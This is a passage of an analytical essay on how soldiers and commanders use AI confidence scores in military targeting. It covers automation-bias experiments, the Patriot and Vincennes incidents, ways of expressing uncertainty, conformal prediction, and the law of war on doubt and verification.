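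*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but more detailed information removed the difference. Neither account gives the size of the difference. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias. He calls it a single study with clear limitations, but he is right that legal scholars have often assumed, without testing it, that soldiers defer to machines.

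The Israeli study compared people's willingness to act on advice from a human and from a machine, whereas the cadets' experiment measured what they did when the advice was wrong. Suppose officers approve 80 percent of the strikes that human analysts recommend and 70 percent of those that software recommends, and that a third of the recommendations from each source are wrong. The officers prefer the analysts to the software, but they still approve too many bad strikes from both. "No automation bias" in the Israeli study therefore means that people didn't favour the machine over a human, and they could still have missed its mistakes.

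Aversion can be reasonable too. If soldiers had good reason to think the software less accurate than human analysts, extra caution was justified, particularly where many bystanders might die. If it was as accurate, refusing it more often meant passing up sound recommendations. Fear of blame could also make soldiers cautious. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action.

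*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, found similar doubts in participants' written comments. It compared a robot adviser with a human one on decisions where saving more lives conflicted with moral principles. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those with the robot mentioned following it blindly. But people can't always tell what influenced them, so such comments are weaker evidence than a change of answer. Also, someone who distrusts a computer's morals may still trust it to recognise a truck.

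Greater scepticism about each recommendation doesn't guarantee fewer mistaken strikes. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 80 percent of the targets from people and only 40 percent of those from the software, approvals would still rise from 80 to 7,300. An army could therefore use software to attack far more people than before even if its soldiers distrusted it.

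### What these simulations can't establish about combat

The experiments conflict less than they appear to. Civilians deferred most often on a memory task, where they couldn't check the answer, and less often when identifying aircraft, where they partly could. Cadets who were good at identifying aircraft seldom accepted wrong advice. The Israeli study compared attitudes towards two sources. Deference probably depends at least as much on how unsure people are and whether they can check for themselves as on whether they serve in the military.

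None of the experiments with the robot or the aircraft tested the effect of showing people a figure like the 90 percent in the opening example. The aircraft adviser came only with a sentence about its testing. The researchers assigned that sentence at random in each round, so it didn't indicate whether the advice was right. A percentage could reduce over-reliance if it dropped when the software was likely to be wrong, or increase it if it stayed high even then. The experiments also didn't involve matching faces, where the operator has a reference photograph but may be bad at comparing strangers' faces.

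Participants had little at stake. Cadets could earn bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course for completing the survey, whether or not their answers were right. In the robot experiments, participants said the warning about children made the task feel serious, but nobody could be hurt. Real danger might make soldiers more careful, or it might make them quicker to fire because hesitating could get a friend killed. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

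These experiments also can't show how people behave after months with the same system. In the aircraft and robot experiments, about half of the advice was wrong, and nobody saw more than 12 cases. According to a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An analyst whose software is right 98 percent of the time might see 49 correct recommendations for every wrong one, and gradually stop checking them. The experiments could therefore understate overtrust in accurate software, although such software also makes fewer mistakes for people to miss.

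Long use may also affect people's own judgement. In an experiment reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. The bias also carried over to ambiguous cases. If an army asks experienced users for an unaided opinion as an independent check on its software, their answers may therefore repeat the software's errors.

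Professional skill does not ensure that people successfully combine their own judgement with a machine's. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports that giving AI predictions to professional radiologists did not improve their performance on average. The predictions could still have helped in many cases and hurt in as many others. Radiologists work in calmer conditions than targeting staff and can often find out later whether they were right.

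Most importantly, the experiments tested individuals, but officers in an army act under orders. If a commander tells them to treat a list as approved, they may accept its errors without trusting it. Kahn and colleagues make this distinction, and suggest in a footnote that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. They also think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. The officers quoted by +972 Magazine would disagree about the seconds, but their account supports the point about orders. They described an army that had approved the list and pressed for more targets, a policy that more sceptical operators would not have fixed.

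### Patriot, the *Vincennes* and "accept, accept, accept"

The Pentagon responds to worries about automation by saying that humans make the decisions. Kahn and colleagues note that the United States has policies to ensure human oversight of the use of force. But a person can make the final decision and still contribute very little to it, as the US Army found with its Patriot air defence system in 2003.

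Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can identify and fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, it was involved in three friendly fire incidents. In two of them, it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that in some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a human operator confirmed an attack on a track the system had misidentified. Confirming such an attack is an error of commission, made here by trained soldiers in combat.

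The operators' training and instructions had encouraged this trust. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement, and Patriot had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. The default was automatic because a crew has very little time to stop a ballistic missile, and hesitation could kill the people it is defending. But the same quick trust is dangerous when the target turns out to be a friendly aircraft. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also blamed the system's displays, software and operating procedures, so automation bias was only part of the cause.

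In 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The crew reported a descending military aircraft, although the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly shown a climbing civilian one. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship the year before. It isn't clear whether the crew distrusted AEGIS or simply misread its information under stress, but the case is often presented as the opposite of Patriot, with people overruling a machine that was right. Either way, the Navy's preference for human judgement did not prevent the error.

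Both disasters are better evidence than a simulation that such errors happen in war, but they can't show how often. Investigators look closely at shootdowns of friendly or civilian aircraft, but have much less reason to study cases where an operator rejected a false alarm or where operator and machine were both right.

In a more recent account, Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book on Maven, describes a targeter going through the software's suggestions and clicking "accept, accept, accept". This may have been automation bias. If the software was right 90 percent of the time and he accepted 40 suggestions in a row, the chance that at least one was wrong was over 98 percent. If it was right 99.9 percent of the time, the chance was about 4 percent, and his clicking might have been a reasonable use of his time. To judge whether he trusted the software too much, the army would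 need to know how many of the suggestions he accepted were wrong, and whether he had enough time and information to notice.

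## What helps people use an uncertain figure well?

Seeing the software's confidence helps people decide when to rely on it, but this improves their decisions mainly when they have information the software lacks. Better wording can prevent some misunderstandings. Checking the figure against evidence from a different source probably helps more, but it takes time that armies may not want to spend. Most of the experiments tested civilians on puzzles and everyday classification tasks, so they are only a rough guide to targeting.

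### Words, percentages and frequencies

US intelligence analysts normally express probability in words. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) known as ICD 203, requires them to use one of two sets of terms.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
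| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Both the 90 and the 87 in the opening example become "very likely". Losing the difference does little harm, since few systems are precise enough to justify it. But "very likely" also covers everything from 80 percent, where one judgement in five is wrong, to 95 percent, where one in twenty is. The words are also hard to combine. If it is "very likely" that a man is the right one and "very likely" that he is alone, the chance of both could be anywhere from 64 to 90 percent, assuming the errors are unrelated.

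ICD 203 also separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which reflects the basis for the analyst's judgement, such as the quantity and quality of the sources. An analyst might judge it very likely that a person is alone, but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on only 15 mornings of watching. The directive bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because doing so could confuse readers. A confidence score on a screen is at best a statement of likelihood, so an officer used to intelligence reports could mistake "90 percent confidence" for a comment on how good the sources are.

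These rules followed the failure of the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which contained unexplained confidence language, according to a research brief from the National Intelligence University (NIU). In 2004 Congress ordered reviews of how intelligence reports express uncertainty. The Defense Intelligence Agency had tried percentages decades earlier, putting them in two of its major product lines in a January 1976 experiment, according to an article published by the CIA. Analysts still typically use words, according to Dhami (2018). A writer in The Cipher Brief calls the seven-band scale cumbersome, says analysts seldom use it, and recalls debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely".

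People can read the same percentage differently. War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile* describes a hypothetical soldier whose drone reports three men with a 59 percent chance of being hostile. One soldier might treat this as a coin toss, and another as close to certain. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) note in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that researchers also differ, with some studies treating 75 percent as high confidence and others as medium.

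A natural frequency, such as "13 of 100 scenes like this held someone else," might be clearer. It shows how often the system is wrong and makes the reader ask which 100 scenes were counted. Such a sentence would also be hard to write honestly about a similarity score, because nobody has counted the cases. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, told participants that a model was correct "N times out of 10" on similar cases, because earlier research suggested that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. Everyone who saw the model's confidence saw it in this form, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the wording helped.

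A range can show how little evidence there is. For those 15 mornings, "between 60 and 98 percent" would give a commander a reason to keep watching. Vaguer warnings may be less useful. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged language made people less confident and less willing to accept an AI's answers, but no more accurate.

### Does showing confidence improve decisions?

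Zhang and colleagues asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, using facts such as age, occupation and marital status. After making a prediction, participants could switch to a model's prediction. Only some saw the model's confidence, which was well calibrated. Participants alone were right 65 percent of the time, and the model was right 75 percent of the time.

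People who saw the model's confidence switched to its answer more often when that confidence was above 80 percent, while those who did not see it switched about equally often at every level. Showing the confidence did not make people's final answers significantly more accurate. The study was small enough to miss a modest gain, but Zhang and colleagues plausibly suggest that accuracy did not improve because the same cases were hard for both people and the model.

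In an invented example, software identifies people in 60 clear pictures and 40 hazy ones, and shows its true accuracy for each kind, 90 percent for clear pictures and 60 percent for hazy ones. Two analysts, each right 70 percent of the time without the software, follow it on clear pictures and use their own judgement on hazy ones.

| | Right on 60 clear pictures | Right on 40 hazy pictures | Total |
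|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 54 | 24 | 78 |
| Analyst A alone | 48 | 22 | 70 |
| Analyst B alone | 36 | 34 | 70 |
| Analyst A with software | 54 | 22 | 76 |
| Analyst B with software | 54 | 34 | 88 |

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2022 mathematical framework by Steyvers and colleagues in which the best way to combine a person with software depends on how correlated their skills are, as well as on calibration. Suppose two analysts use a display that is equally well calibrated for both. Analyst A has the same hazy pictures as the software and reads them no better, so he would do better to accept its answer every time. Analyst B has an informant near the house, so only B has something to add when the software's confidence is low.

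Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed more than 100 experiments across many tasks. They found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combinations tended to bring gains where people were better than the AI and losses where the AI was better. This is a demanding comparison, since a team can do better than unaided people and still do worse than the AI alone.

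Fregosi and colleagues report a much larger benefit from good confidence labels, but they use "calibrated" in an unusual sense, to mean that the label fits the individual piece of advice (high confidence when it is right, low when it is wrong). In their study, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles. After each answer, they saw advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label fitted the advice and by only 2 points when it didn't.

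No real system could produce only fitting labels, because that would require identifying which of its answers were wrong. A calibrated system is wrong on one in ten of the answers it rates 90 percent likely to be correct, and Fregosi and colleagues would class those cases as miscalibrated. The puzzles also appeared in a fixed order with fixed labels, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

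The experiment is better evidence of how much weight people give to confidence labels. The labels matched whether the advice was right in 8 of the 15 puzzles marked high or low, hardly better than chance, but participants still followed them. Fregosi and colleagues' measure of automation bias was over three times as high when wrong advice was marked high confidence as when it was marked low. People were also much more likely to reject right advice when it was marked low. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which exaggerating an AI's confidence sometimes made people more accurate. An army that exaggerated its figures this way couldn't safely use them in further calculations.

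When people decide whether to accept a system's answers, the accuracy they have observed seems to matter more than the system's stated confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites research by Rechkemmer and Yin that found this effect. Participants in such studies usually learn the right answer within seconds, but targeting staff may never learn it and would then have to rely on the stated figure.

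### Refusing to answer, or giving several answers

Software can decline to answer when its confidence is low and leave the case to a person. This helps only if confidence drops when the software is likely to be wrong, which mostly did not happen in the tests with simulated cloud. The person who gets the declined cases also needs a way to do better on them than the software would, or will end up in the same position as Analyst A.

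Conformal prediction returns a set of all the answers that the software can't reasonably rule out. Suppose engineers want the set to contain the right answer 90 percent of the time, and have 19 labelled pictures that they did not use to train the classifier. They take three steps.

1. For each of the 19 pictures, they subtract the probability the classifier gave the right label from 1. An ambulance to which it gave a 25 percent chance of being an ambulance scores 0.75, and a high score means a bad miss.
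2. They sort the scores and take the one in position (19 + 1) × 0.90 = 18, counting from the lowest. Say it is 0.80.
3. For a new picture, they keep every label that would score below 0.80, which means every label with a probability above 20 percent.

| New picture | Pickup truck | Ambulance | Bus | Software returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 7% | 3% | Pickup truck |
| Second | 55% | 40% | 5% | Pickup truck or ambulance |
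| Third | 40% | 35% | 25% | Any of the three |

The method works even if the classifier's percentages are badly calibrated. If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order, so it falls within the first 18 places 90 percent of the time. The second result could be valuable to an operator, since a plain classifier would have reported a pickup truck and left out the ambulance.

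*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such sets on 450 people, who named objects in pictures, sorted online comments by emotion or classified names in sentences. A third got no help, a third always saw the model's top three answers, and a third saw conformal sets. Both kinds of set contained the right answer about equally often. People with conformal sets were the most accurate on all three tasks, but they weren't consistently faster. On the comments, they were right 59 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw three answers. The model's first choice was right 67 percent of the time, so people with conformal sets still did worse than the model alone.

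The 90 percent guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hide a total failure on a small group. If 5 of every 100 vehicles are ambulances, the software could leave "ambulance" out of the set for all five and still meet the guarantee. Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania gave a similar warning at a 2022 workshop on AI in the US Army, described in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023). Engineers can calibrate each group separately, but Roth pointed out that the groups of interest often overlap.

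The average is even more misleading for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the software judges whether a target is alone in 100 scenes, and its output includes the correct answer in 90 of them, just meeting a 90 percent guarantee. In 50 scenes it returns both "alone" and "not alone", which can't be wrong but doesn't help the commander. All ten errors are therefore among the 50 scenes with a definite answer, so those answers are right only 80 percent of the time. A commander who strikes only when the software rules out "not alone" might believe he can be 90 percent certain.

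The commander also can't tell which answer in a set is more likely. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that this makes it hard to predict how even a rational person would use the set, whereas it is fairly clear how to use a calibrated probability. The software could show the probabilities too, but they would need to be calibrated separately.

The guarantee also fails if new pictures differ from the 19, as they would if the enemy started painting trucks to look like ambulances. Roth presented a newer method that he said tolerates unexpected changes and covers overlapping groups. The method corrects itself as cases come in, so an army would presumably have to learn the right answer soon after each case, which it often can't do.

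### Showing whether the software was tested on cases like this one

Oktenli proposes that software should always show whether a case falls within the conditions for which engineers validated it. If the case falls outside them, or if calibrated confidence is too low for the stakes, the system's authority to act should automatically shrink and pass to a person. He argues that an army can't enforce an instruction to trust machines appropriately, but can write this requirement into a contract and audit it. Being enforceable is an advantage, but his article is an opinion piece and reports no test of the idea.

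A system can easily check some conditions, such as the camera model, altitude, time of day and district, against a list of what engineers tested. This check would have caught the change to a cheaper camera in the earlier example. Other changes don't show in the image. A street where 1 man in 100 is a fighter can look exactly like one where 30 in 100 are, and a good decoy looks like a real target.

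Software that detects unfamiliar cases will also make errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are unlike anything in testing, and the software catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. It raises 135 warnings, 95 of them false, so operators may start to ignore the warnings. It also misses ten unfamiliar cases. Operators would see those ten marked as within the tested range, and could trust their figures more than they would have without the check.

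For some outputs, a tested range is hard to define. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) argues that validation and calibration are good grounds for trusting software that classifies vehicles. They help least with plans and predictions of enemy intent, because nobody can know in advance whether these are right, and people may disagree even afterwards.

Showing people the information the software used may be a more practical start. Karen Feigh of the Georgia Institute of Technology told the Army workshop about a study that improved people's awareness of the situation behind the software's suggestions. Participants performed better overall, trusted the software less and were better at noticing its mistakes. On a targeting screen, this could mean showing the date of each record and the original words behind a translation. The age of the database entry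 for the Minab school might have been more useful to a reviewer than any percentage.

### Judging first and checking independently

If an analyst writes down a judgement before seeing the software's, the army gets a second opinion. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues from the US Army's research laboratory, describes this measure and two similar ones, delaying the software's advice and showing it only on request. It cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures led people to rely on advice more appropriately, though people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more. In a study of computer-aided visual search, a task like reading medical scans, people missed fewer targets when they saw the computer's marks only after searching the picture themselves.

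Making a judgment before seeing the machine's answer isn't enough if the person has little information. In the robot experiments, participants answered before they heard the robot, and still reversed most of the answers it contradicted. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examines 206 cases in which 27 people's first answers differed from an AI's. They adopted the AI's answer 82 percent of the time when they had been least confident and 36 percent of the time when they had been most confident. Deferring more when less confident was sensible if their confidence was a good guide to their accuracy.

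A second source helps only if it can be right when the first is wrong. Suppose a man has a 1 in 10 chance of being a fighter. One program rates his calls and another rates his movements. Each flags 90 percent of fighters and 10 percent of other people. A flag from the first program raises the chance that he is a fighter to 50 percent. If the programs' errors are unrelated, a flag from the second raises that chance to 90 percent.

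But suppose both programs use data from the same phone, and the second flags everyone the first flags. Once the first program has flagged the man, the second will flag him whether or not he is a fighter, so the chance that he is one stays at 50 percent. Ten more programs like this wouldn't change that. If the man has lent the phone to his brother, all of them will be wrong, though their agreement might look overwhelming on the screen.

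Human sources can have the same fault. Two informants count as one if the second is repeating what the first told him. Dhami warns that miscommunicated uncertainty can compound errors when agencies rely on one another's earlier reports. A reviewer should trace each item to its origin and ask what single mistake could explain all of them. For the phone, a camera or a person who can confirm who is carrying it would be a useful check.

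### Training and time

Writing in War on the Rocks, a US military pilot and a data engineer recommend teaching soldiers basic statistics and psychology. They would also give units "application translators", officers or sergeants who understand the software and can explain it, much as maintainers do for aircraft. Intelligence agencies already have to train analysts in ODNI's standards every year. Both proposals are sensible, but the article doesn't test whether such training improves decisions. It also makes an easy mistake when it explains the 59 percent by saying that 59 times out of 100 the group "will be deemed hostile". That describes how often the group would be judged hostile, but a calibrated 59 percent means that 59 of 100 such groups *are* hostile.

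Operators can't learn from lessons in probability whether today's figures are reliable. Marusich and colleagues write that trust tends to lag behind changes in a system's reliability, and that failures affect it more than successes. Since people respond strongly to accuracy they have seen for themselves, an army could have operators regularly practise on recent pictures with known answers, taken from the cameras and districts they work with. This would cost little, and engineers could also take a drop in accuracy as a warning.

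Armies object that checks take time. Pfaff writes that the US Army's new command systems aim for "decision advantage", which means deciding both faster and better than the enemy. These goals often conflict, and speed is much easier to measure. An army that measures only speed will count the time that checks take without counting the mistakes they prevent.

Whether a review delays a strike depends on the target. Spending 30 minutes on each of the 1,000 targets that US forces hit on the first day of the war with Iran would have taken 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. Central Command's civilian harm team had one person. But many of those targets were buildings that had stood for years, and staff could have reviewed them before the war without delaying any strikes.

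A man in a courtyard may leave during a half-hour review, and a crew facing an incoming missile has no time for a review. Even if the man stays, other people may arrive in the meantime, so a unit should check his identity first and leave the check for people nearby until the end.

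## How certain must an attacker be, and can a percentage settle it?

The law of war sets no percentage for how certain an attacker must be. Attackers must do everything feasible to find out whether a person is a civilian, and must treat him as one in case of doubt. Commanders have to judge how much doubt is too much. A fixed minimum score such as 95 percent could stop an army from acting on weak evidence, but attackers would still have to check anyone who scored above it.

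### The treaty and who has joined it

The main legal text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50, if there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, an attacker must consider them one. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. It also forbids attacks expected to cause incidental civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not.

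Under these rules, the 90 in the opening example bears on whether the man is a lawful target, which is where the presumption applies, while the 87 bears mainly on incidental harm. A 13 percent chance that someone else is there doesn't rule out a strike, but the commander has to weigh it.

Read literally, Article 50 would prohibit almost every attack, since any figure below 100 percent leaves some doubt. Rosenzweig and Pacholska write that lawyers generally accept less than absolute certainty but disagree about how much less. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the presumption applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it doesn't override his duty to protect his troops. A 40 percent chance that a man is a civilian surely counts as substantial doubt and a 1 percent chance probably doesn't, but lawyers could disagree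 about 10 percent.

The definition of a civilian also depends on the type of conflict. ICRC's *Civilian person*, a page from the Red Cross's legal casebook, defines a civilian in a war between states as anyone outside the armed forces who is not part of a *levée en masse*, a population that takes up arms against an invader. In other armed conflicts, a civilian is anyone who belongs to neither state forces nor an organised armed group. The separate treaty for those conflicts, Additional Protocol II, doesn't contain the sentence about doubt.

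Some of the states most involved in AI-assisted targeting never joined Additional Protocol I. *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, an encyclopedia article, lists 175 parties as of June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but did not ratify it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Customary law still binds these states. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, treats proportionality, precautions and the distinction between civilians and fighters as customary rules. The presumption of civilian status in case of doubt has been more controversial, especially in the United States.

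### US rules and "near certainty"

Since its July 2023 revision, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual has required commanders to presume that a person is protected unless the information available at the time indicates that he is a lawful target. The manual had previously rejected it on the ground that customary law contained no such presumption. The change puts the burden of proof on the attacker, but the manual doesn't specify how strong the information has to be, so it doesn't settle whether a rating of 70 is enough or 99 is required.

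US policy has sometimes been stricter than the law. Guidelines that the White House summarised in May 2013 required "near certainty" that a counterterrorism strike would not injure or kill non-combatants (Childress and Boghani, 2015, *Why the U.S. Doesn’t Always Know Who It’s Killing in Drone Strikes*). US intelligence analysts use "nearly certain" for probabilities of 95 to 99 percent. If the White House had meant the same thing, a strike with an 87 percent chance that the target was alone would have failed the test, assuming anyone with him was likely to be a civilian and within reach of the weapon. But the published summary gave no percentage. It also didn't define a combatant, so officials could count more people as combatants and thereby become more certain that no non-combatant would die.

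A strike in January 2015 killed two hostages of al-Qaeda, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The CIA believed the compound belonged to al-Qaeda but didn't know exactly who was inside. President Obama called the operation "fully consistent with the guidelines". If he was right, either the planners were mistaken in their near certainty that no civilians were there, or they were confident about the building and took too little account of who might be in it. One case can't show which is more common, since even a 99 percent standard would allow one failure in a hundred.

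The 2013 "near certainty" standard was a policy, so presidents could change it without changing the law. The first Trump administration loosened the rules in 2017, and the Biden administration restored a near-certainty standard for civilians in 2022. According to press reports in early 2025, the second Trump administration had given commanders more freedom again, so the 2013 standard may no longer govern US strikes.

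### What a threshold implies

A simple calculation connects a minimum percentage to a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that killing a civilian by mistake is *k* times as bad as letting a fighter go, and that *p* is the true probability that the man is a fighter. Striking risks the first mistake with a probability of 1 − *p*. Holding fire risks the second with a probability of *p*. Striking does less expected harm only if

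*k*(1 − *p*) < *p*, which means *p* > *k* / (*k* + 1).

| How many times worse it is to kill a civilian than to spare a fighter | Minimum probability for a strike |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 90.9% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |

If killing a civilian counts as 10 times as harmful as letting a fighter go, the threshold for a strike is a probability of about 90.9 percent that the man is a fighter, so a man at 90 percent falls just below it. A hundred strikes on such men would kill 10 civilians, which counts as 100 units of harm, and would prevent the 90 units of harm from letting 90 fighters go. Many systems have calibration errors far larger than this gap of less than one percentage point. The calculation doesn't apply if the 90 is a similarity score rather than a probability.

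The formula can also show what an existing threshold implies. The 80 percent minimum that The National reported for Israel would mean that killing a civilian is four times as bad as sparing a fighter. The same article's sliding scale, 95 percent for a low-value target and 60 percent for a high-value one, implies ratios of 19 and 1.5. If a civilian's life counts equally in both cases, the scale treats sparing a senior commander as nearly 13 times as bad as sparing a junior fighter. I think there is good reason to make armies write down their ratios, because they would then have to defend them.

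### Bystanders and the option to wait

The model covers only the man targeted. Suppose that in the 13 percent of cases in which he isn't alone, one civilian is with him and dies in the strike. An average strike then kills 0.13 bystanders. At a ratio of 10, that adds 1.3 units of harm, more than the one unit gained by killing a fighter, so no strike would be justified even if the attacker were certain of the target. At equal weights, the minimum certainty rises from 50 to 56.5 percent.

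The law lets an attacker accept some incidental civilian deaths if they are not excessive, but forbids directing an attack at a civilian, whatever the military gain. Giving every civilian death the same weight is therefore too strict about bystanders in some cases. It may also be too permissive about the target, since it would allow a strike on someone who is probably a civilian if sparing a fighter would do enough harm.

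The model also assumes that the commander must strike now or let the man go. Suppose that an hour of watching would establish for certain whether he is a fighter, but there is a 20 percent chance that he leaves first. Waiting then avoids every mistaken killing and loses one fighter in five. At a ratio of 10, striking immediately is better only if

10(1 − *p*) < 0.2*p*, or *p* > 98.0 percent.

If waiting to check the target's identity carried a 90 percent chance of losing him, the minimum certainty needed to strike would be 91.7 percent. A commander could therefore be right to strike one man at 92 percent but wrong to strike another at 97 percent if there was time to check the second man. The minimum would be lower if the man were about to fire on soldiers, because soldiers could die during the wait.

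Article 57 requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, which a fixed threshold of certainty does not capture well. Rosenzweig and Pacholska call this duty an obligation of means, not of result. A commander who makes every feasible check and reasonably concludes that a man is a fighter may have acted lawfully in killing him, even if he was a civilian. But skipping an easy phone call to verify the target because the screen shows 99 percent may break the rule, even if the man turns out to be a fighter.

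### The dispute over numbers

Lawyers' arguments about numbers have mostly been about proportionality. Andersin quotes the Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein, who wrote that military advantage and civilian casualties are "incomparable in a quantifiable manner". Planners can estimate how many civilians will die, but they have no common unit for comparing those deaths with the capture of a bridge. Andersin agrees and adds that no preset number of deaths can decide whether an attack is proportionate.

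Andersin cites Michael Schmitt and Marco Sassòli, who think it may become possible to program a version of the proportionality rule. Sassòli has argued that the law depends on an objective assessment of facts and doesn't require subjective value judgements that machines can't make. This seems too optimistic about proportionality, since calling harm "excessive" is a value judgement even when nobody disputes the facts.

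Dinstein's objection is much weaker against requiring a minimum probability that the army has the right man, because he either is or isn't the person sought, and testers can count how often such identifications are correct. A person's status is harder to assess this way. Andersin argues that deciding whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities requires a qualitative analysis of what he is doing and intends to do. But a commander who says he is "fairly sure" that someone is a fighter faces the same difficulty, so the difficulty isn't a reason to prefer words to numbers.

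One argument for fixed limits is that people's judgments differ so much without them. In a 2020 study by Daniel Statman and colleagues, which Andersin describes, legal and military experts could not agree on the maximum acceptable number of civilian deaths in the cases they assessed. If commanders disagree as much, a family's safety depends partly on which commander is on duty. But this disagreement also suggests that a limit would be hard to choose, because states that can't agree on how many deaths are excessive may not agree on whether to require 90 or 95 percent certainty either.

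From 2011, the US military used cut-off values for expected civilian deaths, above which a commander needed a superior's approval. It had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018. The values weren't legal limits, but critics feared that commanders would regard any number of deaths below the cut-off as acceptable. A minimum of 90 percent certainty could have the same effect, because commanders might not look further into a man scored at 91 percent.

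An army could reduce this risk by using the number only as a minimum. Nobody could authorise a strike based on software output that fell below it, and staff would still have to make every feasible check when the output was above it. The minimum would also have to be hard to change, since Lavender's operators reportedly lowered its threshold on days when they were short of targets.

### A face is evidence of identity, not status

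Rosenzweig and Pacholska argue that no rule of the law of war prohibits face recognition in targeting as such. Armies usually attack enemy soldiers because they are soldiers, so their individual identities seldom matter. Identity matters in a targeted killing, when an army has decided in advance to attack a particular person. If the software picks out the wrong man and he is another fighter, they see no obvious violation. If he is a civilian, the question is whether the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target, and using software that wasn't reliable enough could itself breach their duty.

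They compare two imagined operations. In one, a drone's software recognises the target and a unit commander gives the order to attack. In the other, an armed drone recognises a woman who is alone in a secluded place and kills her without a further decision. They see no legal difference between the two if the commander acts on the match immediately, with no other confirmation. They would see one if the commander had a chance to corroborate the match first.

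They also warn that face recognition could encourage armies to attack people for what they did in the past. It can correctly match a man to a photograph from an old battle after he has stopped fighting, and killing him as a punishment would be unlawful. Improving the match from 90 to 99.9 percent would not help prevent this.

Andersin reaches a similar conclusion about systems like Lavender. Face recognition can confirm that someone is a person already in the database, but somebody still has to decide whether that person is a lawful target. Andersin also cites the legal scholar William Boothby's argument that an army with face recognition may be obliged to use it, because the law requires every feasible step to verify a target. This argument is persuasive where the software has proved reliable in similar conditions, but otherwise an extra match could give a commander false reassurance.

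Andersin's main recommendation is that commanders take enough time to verify what the software recommends and learn enough about it to know when it might fail. The article acknowledges that the law doesn't settle how much time or technical training a commander needs. The article also argues that the duty to take constant care to spare civilians may require developers to train software on data from people like those it will be used on.

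The article says that a false positive rate of 0.1 percent in a group of 200,000 people would wrongly identify 2,000 of them, but the correct figure is 200. It also argues that if Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the 37,000 people on its list, and the army attacked them all, then the army unlawfully targeted 3,700 people. An error rate can't establish that, because an honest mistake after proper verification may be lawful. But if officers made no real attempt to verify targets, they could have broken the law in the other 90 percent of cases too.

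### People make mistakes too

Rosenzweig and Pacholska also come closest to proposing a numerical threshold. They put human accuracy in recognising faces at 97.53 percent, and suggest that if the pictures are good and the software's "confirmation rate" is higher than that, there seems to be no need for a person to check the match, especially when time is short. They add that software, unlike soldiers in combat, is not tired or under stress. However, they regard a human check as the main safeguard against unreliable software in current field conditions.

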